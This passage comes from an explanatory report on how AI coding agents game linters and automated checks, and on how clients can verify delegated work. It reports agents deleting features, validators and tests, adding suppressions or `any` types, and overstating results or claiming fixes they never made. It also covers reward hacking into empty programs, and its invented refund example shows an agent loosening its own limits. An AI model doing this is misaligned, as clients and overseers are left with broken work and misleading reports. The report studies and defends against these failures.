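| Model | Help | Defect gone | Feature removed | Working repair |
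|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | None | 38% | 13 runs | 26% |
| Haiku | Findings | 86% | 19 runs | 54% |
| Haiku | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 7 runs | 69% |
| Sonnet | None | 72% | 31 runs | 46% |
| Sonnet | Findings | 97% | 29 runs | 70% |
| Sonnet | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 2 runs | 90% |
| Fable | None | 80% | 44 runs | 45% |
| Fable | Findings | 100% | 17 runs | 85% |
| Fable | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 0 runs | 93% |

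Working alone, Fable removed the defects in 80% of runs but produced a working repair in only 45%, mostly because it deleted the feature in 44 of the 125 runs. A client who checked only whether the defects were gone would have ranked Fable above Sonnet, although Sonnet made about as many working repairs. More than half of Fable's deletions were on pull requests that broke an architectural rule, such as the ban on importing the web layer.

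Accurate findings did not reliably stop the deletions. Without the deletion check, Sonnet removed the feature about as often as it did alone, and Haiku did so more often. Turning the check on cut the deletions sharply for all three models but hardly changed the share of runs in which the defect was gone. A report that lists only rule violations would therefore look almost the same either way. The check added between 13% and 42% to the cost of a run. For Fable, its effect on working repairs could be due to chance, partly because nine of the rewrites in one project didn't compile. (The agents had no compiler to test them with.)

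The deletion check looks for missing or emptied files, so it can't detect a feature removed from inside a file. Wynter rechecked the 851 runs counted as repaired across all the experiments and found 21 in which a Python file remained but had lost the behaviour the pull request added. In these cases the agent had deleted a validator, much like the refund validator above, to remove a forbidden import. Another four repairs were stubs, placeholder code that does nothing useful.

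An agent can also leave violations behind because the list of findings is incomplete. One pull request added a required argument to a shared function but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and the next report listed no findings. When Haiku was not given the findings, it solved the whole problem in all five runs. The two larger models gave the argument a default value every time, which repaired all four calls.

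Ordinary tools would not have reported many of the violations to an agent. Nine free ones, including Semgrep, Pylint and SonarQube, together found 8 of the 31 defects with their standard settings. CodeAssure found at least part of all 31, but it had been given each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that Wynter planted violations of. The comparison is good evidence for writing a project's own rules into its checks, but provides little evidence about which product is better.

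Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the company's team also wrote the program that scored the runs. The outcome of every run is public, but the edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The comparison between working alone and working with findings is the most exposed to this conflict of interest, since the agent with findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. The comparison with and without the deletion check is less exposed because everything else stayed the same. All the runs used one company's models on fairly small changes, so the rates could be quite different for other companies' models or larger changes.

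### Types that accept anything

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by coding agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript projects. The agents' pull requests added the `any` type 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for people's.

That is nine times as many, but the effect size is small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, is 0.32. This implies a spread of about 6, which is large compared with an average of 2.16, so a minority of pull requests with very many additions probably account for much of the difference. Agents also varied, with Cursor adding about two and a half for each one it removed and GitHub Copilot removing more than it added.

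The tasks may have differed too, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' pull requests used about six kinds of advanced type feature on average, compared with fewer than three in people's, so the agents may have been writing more code or more complicated code. The count of `any` per pull request isn't adjusted for size, and it doesn't separate uses that silence an error from uses that describe data whose type really is unknown. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't include the errors the agents were trying to clear.

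Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. They accepted 25.3% of the people's and rejected only 2.6%, so most of the people's were apparently still waiting for a decision. The agents' higher acceptance rate is therefore only weak evidence that the extra `any`s didn't deter reviewers.

*Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) describes a parallel case in Python, comparing Aider, a coding assistant, with SALT, a system that uses static analysis to help a language model add types to existing code. The type checker raised about as many alarms for Aider as for SALT. But Aider used `Any` as the whole type 82.3% more often, which can silence an alarm that a precise type would raise. Two pieces of code with the same number of findings can therefore differ considerably in how much the checker could examine.

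### How often agents add suppressions

There are few good counts of the suppressions that agents add on their own initiative. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, which documents a tool that reports unexplained suppressions, describes them as a frequent shortcut by AI assistants but gives no figures. Pohle's trial counted 409 suppressions, but its agents, like the one that Joos and colleagues built, had instructions to suppress findings in certain cases.

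*Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, a page in an online catalogue of faults in AI-written code, reports that a project called pollypm has 1,066 comments that switch off Ruff's rule on catch-all error handlers. The catalogue's page on *Swallowed Exceptions* traces the number to an audit by the project's maintainer, issue 1355 in its repository, but gives it as the number of handlers that catch every error and do nothing. According to that page, "almost all" of these handlers have the comment, so the number of suppressions is somewhat lower than 1,066, though the exact figure is unknown.

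It is also unclear whether an agent wrote the comments, which the same page attributes to "the developer (or the AI)". A large total in one project doesn't show that an agent wrote them, since one of the popular Python projects that Hu and colleagues studied had 3,200 suppressions. The catalogue also mentions 388 suppressions of the unused-import rule in Microsoft's apm project, but some of those could be in files that import names for other code to use.

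A more useful study would take changes known to come from agents, run the linter before and after each one, and classify each finding that disappeared as a repair, a suppression or a deletion. It would also need the same figures for people doing similar tasks.

### Training on an analyser's score

Some researchers use analysers to train models as well as to check the models' work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score comes only from an analyser, the model can easily do well by producing an empty program, which has no findings.

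Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, report that this happened in their early experiments. A model that earned its reward only for code without findings learned to produce empty programs or nothing but comments. Their method, called REAL, averages two rewards:

reward = ½ × (1 if there are no findings, otherwise 0) + ½ × share of tests passed

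They compared different rewards on a set of programming problems, using Mypy, a type checker for Python, as the analyser. These are the results for the smallest and largest of their three models:

| Model | Reward | Passes all tests | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Before training | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Findings only | 4% | 99.8% | 4% |
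| 0.5 billion parameters | Findings and tests | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| 7 billion parameters | Before training | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| 7 billion parameters | Findings only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| 7 billion parameters | Findings and tests | 67% | 92% | 62% |

With the findings-only reward, almost all of the small model's programs were clean, but almost all were wrong. The larger model lost only about three points of correctness, perhaps because it could already write tidy, correct code. Adding the tests to the reward improved the results for both models. But the same type checker determined both the reward and the score, so we can't tell from the table how many of the clean programs had precise types and how many used `Any`.

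Rewarding only passing tests can cause the opposite failure, in which programs work but have security findings. On a set of database tasks, it raised the larger model's share of correct programs from 65% to 87%, while the share without security findings fell from 88% to 6%.

Averaging the two rewards leaves a loophole. A program that fails every test but has no findings scores ½, the same as one that passes every test and has a single finding. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 studies, recommends that, where programs can be tested, secondary rewards count only once the code works. Under that rule, the first program would earn nothing.

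Kadam's review of 628 studies found the same pattern more widely. Optimising a single automated measure of quality led to repairs that passed the analyser but did not satisfy reviewers, and to trained models that produced trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted, so most would have missed damage to other aspects.

There is also good evidence that training a model on an analyser's score can improve its code. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small models with a reward that gave 50% of the weight to an analyser's score, 30% to tests and 20% to correct formatting. To check whether a model had only learned to raise its score, they showed people pairs of programs, one from a model trained with the analyser's score and one from a model trained without it. The people didn't know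 which was which, and they preferred the program from the model trained with the score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons.

That is strong evidence that one of the models, Qwen 2.5 3B, learned to write better code. Its programs also passed 69% of tests on average, compared with 57% for the version trained without the analyser's score. The people didn't judge the other two models, one of which, OLMo 2 1B, had a better analyser score but passed fewer tests (22% against 31%). Despite their disagreement, both this study and the one by Yao and colleagues support using analyser scores alongside tests. In every comparison Yao and colleagues made, the combined reward produced more programs that were both correct and free of findings than either reward did alone. All these models were small even when the studies appeared, and larger ones may behave differently.

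### Why agents do it

There are at least four explanations for these edits, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deliberate evasion | The agent recognises that the edit doesn't meet the rule and presents it as a repair |
| Literal reading of the instruction | The edits mostly stop when the instruction says what must survive |
| Habit from training | The same edits appear even when no check is running |
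| A rule the agent can't satisfy | The edits appear mainly where the agent has no permitted way to comply |

A rule that the agent can't satisfy could explain the case in *Mid-Harness*, where the error was in a file that the agent could not modify, but not most of the deletions in Wynter's study. With the deletion check on, the same models usually found a working repair for the same defects, so compliance was possible.

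Wynter suggests that the agent takes its instructions literally. If the faulty code is new, deleting it does "fix any problems this pull request introduces", and it is the shortest way to a clean review. Deletions fell sharply once CodeAssure reported them, which is consistent with this explanation because the report indicated that the feature had to stay. But an agent trying to evade the review would also stop deleting files once deletions were being checked. In 8 of the 70 Python repairs made with the deletion check on, the agent instead removed the behaviour inside the file, which either explanation could also account for.

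Working alone, Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of 25 runs on the five correct pull requests. These had no planted defect to hide and no finding to clear, so evasion is an unlikely explanation. Fable may have assumed from the instruction to fix problems that there were some, and judged the feature to be at fault. Wynter suggests that more capable agents may be more willing to make large changes such as removing code, but didn't test this.

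The online catalogue attributes catch-all error handlers mainly to habit. Tutorials and forum answers often wrap code in such a handler to stop it crashing, and a model that has read thousands of examples may write the same thing without considering what could go wrong. This is plausible, and people suppress correct findings too, but the catalogue offers no test of the explanation. In the TypeScript figures, agents also added `any` more often than people did, which imitation alone may not explain unless the difference comes from the tasks. Reinforcement learning could also create habits. The model that learned to write empty programs did not need to understand the rule it was getting around, because it was rewarded for any program without findings.

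Deliberate evasion is the most serious explanation and the hardest to establish from finished code. Wynter cites studies in which coding agents deleted failing tests, edited them or wrote the expected answers directly into the program. But a deleted file looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the task or meant to deceive. The agent's account of the change is more informative. An agent that reports "Removed the export command because it broke the layering rule" has disclosed its decision, even if the decision is unwelcome. If it reports only "Fixed the layering violation", anyone who doesn't read the change won't know that the command is gone. Wynter has the transcripts of the runs, but the published analysis covers only the outcomes.

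A further experiment could give agents the same defects, with one extra sentence saying that the feature must keep working, and no check for deletions. If the deletions nearly stopped and the features still worked, the most likely cause of the earlier deletions would be that agents took their instructions literally. If agents kept the files but removed the validators inside them, and described this as a repair in their messages, evasion would be much harder to dismiss.

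## Accepting delegated work on the strength of automated checks

A client who finds that an agent deleted a feature to clear a finding can reject the work without knowing why the agent did it. But the client has to notice the deletion first, and it won't appear in a clean report. The following procedure helps to catch such problems before anyone pays a contractor or merges an agent's code ("worker" covers both):

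1. Name the standard, its edition, the tool, its version and the rule set in the task.
2. Keep the rule set and a copy of the tests where the worker can't change them.
3. Run the checks yourself on the delivered work.
4. Compare the findings, suppressions and contents with those from before the work began.
5. Confirm that the work still does its job.
6. Apply a second tool or method that the worker didn't use.
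7. Have a person sample the clauses that no check covers.
8. Accept the work, return it or escalate it.

This might take ten minutes for a change to one paragraph of a web page. The later steps need more time when a mistake could do more harm.

### Fixing the rules in advance

If a task requires only that work "comply with WCAG", the worker can choose the version and the level. "WCAG 2.2, level AA" specifies both. The tool's version also matters because a new release may add or rename rules, so two people using different versions can get different reports on the same work.

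An agent that can edit a project's files can usually edit the linter's settings too. The client can keep the rule set somewhere the worker can read but not edit, and have the checking program ignore any settings delivered with the work. The client can also record a hash of the rule set, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. The worker should still be able to run the checks, because an honest worker will use the findings to correct mistakes before delivery.

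### The worker's own report

A worker's report that the checks pass can be wrong, which is a good reason to run them again. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 16 tasks, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, and had a language model review the full record of every session. Their published example covers an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In 13 of its 32 sessions, the reviews noted claims about testing that were overstated or impossible to verify. In one session, the agent reported success although a formatting check and a build check had failed. In another, it said it had fixed a bug, but the record contained no matching change.

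This model came twelfth of the 17 systems tested. The reviewer was another model, GPT-5.4, and Podivilov and colleagues had not formally compared its reviews with human ones. So 13 in 32 is not an estimate of how often agents in general make false reports. But rerunning a check takes minutes, and would be worth doing even if the rate were much lower.

Other evidence suggests that reporting is a weak point. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 358 tasks with requirements about how to do the work, such as which files to leave alone and which test results to report. In the main comparison, agents met about 41% of the requirements on output and reporting, the lowest rate for any category.

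The same experiment shows why the client needs to test function and compliance separately. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 43.6% of the tasks but met every requirement in only 19.0%. The code therefore worked but broke one or more of the client's requirements in at least 24.6% of the tasks.

### Comparing the work before and after

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied about 302,600 commits by AI coding assistants in 6,299 repositories. They ran the same analysers on each changed file before and after the commit, then matched the two lists of findings. Two findings counted as the same if they had the same rule and message and were on the same or a nearby line, since adding lines above a finding moves it down. An unmatched finding in the later version counted as new if it was on a line that the commit had changed. An unmatched finding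 in the earlier version counted as fixed.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one finding. Of the 464,900 new findings that Liu and colleagues could trace, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for findings more than nine months old, so a client shouldn't count on someone fixing them after acceptance. The study didn't include human commits for comparison, so it doesn't establish whether people would have left fewer.

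The commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. A client who checks only whether the total number of problems fell could accept a change that removes fifty unused variables but exposes the customer database.

In this study, "fixed" means only that the finding disappeared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their later tracking also treats a finding as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. That is reasonable across hundreds of thousands of commits, but a client accepting one piece of work should check each finding that disappeared and record whether the worker repaired the problem, suppressed the finding or removed the code.

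ESLint and Ruff can both ignore the suppression comments in a file, so comparing the results with and without that option shows what the comments hide. The client should also list every file, function and test that is now missing, since Wynter's agents could remove a feature and still get a clean report.

Liu and colleagues counted new findings only on changed lines, which is a sensible way to decide which commit introduced them. But a client deciding whether to accept the work should investigate new findings anywhere in the program, including unchanged code.

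The same comparison works for building models, with object identifiers in place of line numbers. If an architect deletes a door and draws it again, the new door usually gets a new identifier, so the comparison will show one deletion and one addition.

### A second instrument

After a worker has spent hours clearing one tool's findings, that tool is a poorer measure of the work. A second tool helps most if it looks for problems in a different way, because another linter with much the same rules will probably miss the same violations.

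The agents in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* press keys and operate a page's controls as well as reading its code. On pages from 11 scholarly websites, they found 67 of 78 problems that expert auditors had reported (86%), while the rule-based checker Axe found 36%. They also found nine of ten keyboard problems that both Axe and a model without access to the controls had missed.

However, 44% of the agents' findings did not appear in the experts' reports, compared with 10% for Axe. Some of these may be real problems that the experts left out, but a person would have to check them. That many doubtful findings would be tiresome in a tool that runs after every edit, but it is more acceptable in one that runs once, on work that has passed every other check.

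If the client sends the second tool's report to the worker, the worker can start clearing those findings too. It is better to describe the problem in ordinary words, such as "a keyboard user can't leave the search box", and try the same action in the next delivery.

### What a clean sample establishes

A reviewer who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a share p of all the items violate a clause. The chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is:

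(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of items violate the standard, the chance of finding no violations in a sample of 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Saying with 95% confidence that the rate is under 5% means that, if the true rate were 5% or higher, a clean sample of 60 would turn up less than one time in twenty.

The 3/n rule of thumb comes from setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for p. For small values of p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

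p ≈ 3 / n

| Sample | Violations found | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | About 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses the items at random, that the items are independent and that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the worker picks the sample, the result means very little. If 60 product pages come from one template, they are closer to one item than to 60, and a fault in another template could affect every page that uses it, so the reviewer should sample from every template.

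If the reviewer notices only 60% of violations, the limit rises to 3 / (60 × 0.6), or 8.3%. The limit does not hold if the client keeps drawing samples from the same work until one is clean. After a sample fails, the worker should look for the same fault throughout the work, and the reviewer should then draw new items.

Even a sample with no failures supports only a claim about the site's failure rate. A site with 10,000 pictures could have 400 bad text alternatives and still have a failure rate under 5%, but WCAG requires every picture to comply. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes WCAG, updated its evaluation method in July 2026, and the new edition explicitly distinguishes sampled evaluations from claims that a whole website conforms.

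Sampling also treats all violations alike. If only 25 places in a program can send money, somebody should read all 25.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can check every item instead of 60, even against clauses that call for judgement. Recent comparisons with experts are fairly encouraging, but results vary by subject. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a model's verdicts matched the majority view of five senior engineers on 89.4% of 480 items (kappa 0.78). Kappa fell to 0.69 for requirements about the order of steps or about which of two conflicting requirements takes precedence. On legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79.4% agreement between a model and legal experts.

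*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) offers the closest comparison to a published safety standard. Two experts reviewed Gemini 2.5 Flash's assessments of answers about the rules for shipping dangerous goods. One expert accepted 74% of the assessments and the other accepted 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, so current models would probably do better. Even so, a client who assumed 90% agreement for any standard could be badly wrong.

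The kind of error matters as much as the number. Of the cases where Zhu and colleagues' judge model disagreed with the engineers, 41% involved work that met only part of a requirement, which the model tended to pass. In another 19%, the agent had acknowledged a requirement in its report without acting on it, and the model was again more lenient than the engineers. These are serious weaknesses in a judge of work that may comply in form only. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) describes a similar tendency, with models giving positive verdicts in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% in the human reference.

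*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports the opposite error. Jin and Chen gave five models correct and faulty solutions to short programming problems, and the models often rejected correct code. They misjudged code more often when asked to explain their verdict and propose a correction. Some of the models were old, including GPT-4o, but the result suggests that asking a model to look for faults can lead it to report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen's remedy is to run tests on both the original code and the model's proposed correction.

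Before relying on a model, a client should have experts label perhaps 100 examples from its own work, including known violations. It should then count the violations the model misses separately from the model's false alarms.

Using several models can help identify difficult cases. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three finance experts on 4,052 items, and the models' majority vote matched the experts' on 90.4% of them. The models were split on 616 items, and the experts were also split on 60% of those. A split vote among the models is a good reason to send the item to a person.

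Rewording a clause until the models agree may not make them right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this on summaries, health answers and conversations. It reports that rewriting the most disputed criteria brought the models closer to each other than rewriting arbitrary ones did, but had no detectable effect on their agreement with human experts.

A model may also favour work from its own family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same sessions, in which both models had also done the work. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each chose its own family's agent in 18% of all comparisons, and each chose the other's in 5%. A client who delegates work to an agent should probably choose a judge from a different company than the agent's.

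### One acceptance from start to finish

Suppose the company with the payment service asks an agent to add partial refunds. The company decides in advance to return work to the agent if it has faults the agent can fix, and to escalate questions that the reviewer lacks the facts or authority to settle. The agent adds 400 functions and reports that it has cleared 32 old findings and introduced no new ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

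The company runs its own copy of the rules. There were 120 findings before and there are 96 now: 88 old ones and 8 new ones. The reviewer looks at each difference:

| Difference | Number | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| New findings | 8 | Functions with a complexity above 10. The agent had raised the limit to 15 in its own settings |
| Old findings repaired | 21 | All the repairs are sound |
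| Old findings suppressed | 6 | Four are false positives and two are valid |
| Old findings in deleted code | 5 | Four were in unused code. One was in a function that prevented a second refund for the same order |

The company also runs its own copy of the tests, and 411 of 412 pass. The failing test tries to refund an order twice. The agent had deleted that test from the project, so all the remaining tests passed when the agent ran them.

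The company returns the work and asks the agent to restore the protection against double refunds, simplify the eight functions and fix the two valid violations. Sampling the descriptions now would be pointless, because the agent is about to change the code.

The second delivery has no new findings or unexplained deletions, and each of its four suppressions has an approved record. All 412 tests pass. A data-flow analyser that the agent has never used reports nine findings. Eight are false positives, and the ninth is a real fault in old code that the agent didn't touch, so the company adds it to its own list of repairs.

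A reviewer then reads 60 of the 400 new descriptions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. This suggests that probably fewer than about 20 of the 400 are wrong, which the company had decided it could accept. The reviewer also reads all 25 places where a refund can fail, and 24 are fine. In the other one, the program sends the refund request again if the bank doesn't reply within a minute. If the bank received the first request, the customer might get the money twice, and the bank's specification doesn't cover this case.

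The reviewer takes the question to the payments manager, who asks the bank. The bank confirms in writing that it rejects a second request with the same reference number, and the program does reuse the number. The manager files the answer and accepts the work.

The review takes a little over ten hours, not counting the second comparison. This allows five minutes for each of the 40 differences and nine extra findings, two minutes for each description, and ten minutes for each place where a refund can fail. Reading all 400 functions at ten minutes each would take 67 hours. The automated checks save most of the work, but a company that budgets only for running them will skip the steps that revealed the double refund and the question for the bank.

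### Who answers for a pass

The payments manager is responsible for that acceptance, and the record should include the manager's name and the evidence behind the decision. This responsibility is more formal in construction, where US states generally allow engineers to seal only designs they prepared or supervised. An engineer who seals a design takes professional responsibility for it, whatever software checked it.

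A building official's approval doesn't remove that responsibility. Under the International Building Code, a permit does not authorise a violation, so an owner may have to correct one that the official missed. The code also generally protects officials who act in good faith from personal liability. A designer who relies on an authority's automated pass may therefore still be responsible for a mistake the check missed.

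Companies that sell automated compliance can also face legal action over their promises. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against accessiBe. The company sells accessWidget, which website owners add to their pages with a line of code. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe advertised that accessWidget would make any website comply with WCAG within 48 hours.

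The FTC alleged that many sites using accessiBe's tool still had barriers. On one, a picture of steak had the text alternative "Brown bread on white ceramic plate", which would pass a check that tests only whether the text is present. The complaint also alleges that accessiBe's testers found errors on nearly all the sites they examined by hand. It cites experts who say that no automated tool alone can determine whether a site meets accessibility standards.

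accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of April 2025, it had to pay $1 million. It may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG unless it has competent and reliable evidence, meaning evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, by methods that their profession accepts as accurate. It must also keep any test results and complaints that contradict its claims for five years after it last makes them.

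The order binds accessiBe and concerns its advertising, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when someone can't use a customer's website. But it is a useful warning to anyone who plans to write "WCAG compliant" based on a clean report. It is safer to write that the tool reported no violations, and to give its name and version, the pages checked and the date. It is also good to keep the unfavourable evidence, since a later reviewer will need it to judge whether accepting the work was reasonable.

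### Wording for a task or contract

The following draft requires the work to meet the standard and treats the check as evidence that it does, whereas a contract that requires "zero findings" only requires the work to pass the check. A lawyer would need to adapt the draft to local law.

1. The contractor shall deliver work that complies with [standard, edition and level], including the clauses that no automated check covers.
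2. The client will check the work with [tool and version], using the rule set with the hash [code]. A clean report is evidence of compliance, but it does not prove compliance or release the contractor from paragraph 1.
3. The contractor shall not change the rule set or the client's tests, and shall not suppress a finding without the client's written approval.
4. With each delivery, the contractor shall list every suppression, every feature or test removed, and every clause that the work does not meet.
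5. The client may also use other tools and human reviewers, and need not identify them in advance.
6. If the check conflicts with the standard, the contractor shall follow the standard and report the conflict.
7. If the client discovers a violation within [period] after acceptance, the contractor shall correct it at no charge, even if the work passed the check.

A contractor may reasonably object that paragraph 1 could make payment depend on one person's opinion of what "adequate" means. Besides naming a reviewer, the parties can attach a few examples of work that would pass and work that would fail.

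Paragraph 7 is no use against an AI agent, which can't be made to pay for repairs, so the company that uses the agent has to set aside time for them. The agent's instructions can be shorter:

"Follow the whole standard, including the parts the linter doesn't check. Keep every existing feature and test unless the task requires removing it. Don't change the linter's settings. If you can't fix a finding within these limits, leave it in place and explain why."

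The last sentence allows the agent to finish with findings still open. The client has to honour this, because a system that automatically rejects any delivery with an open finding will push the agent back towards suppressing or deleting.
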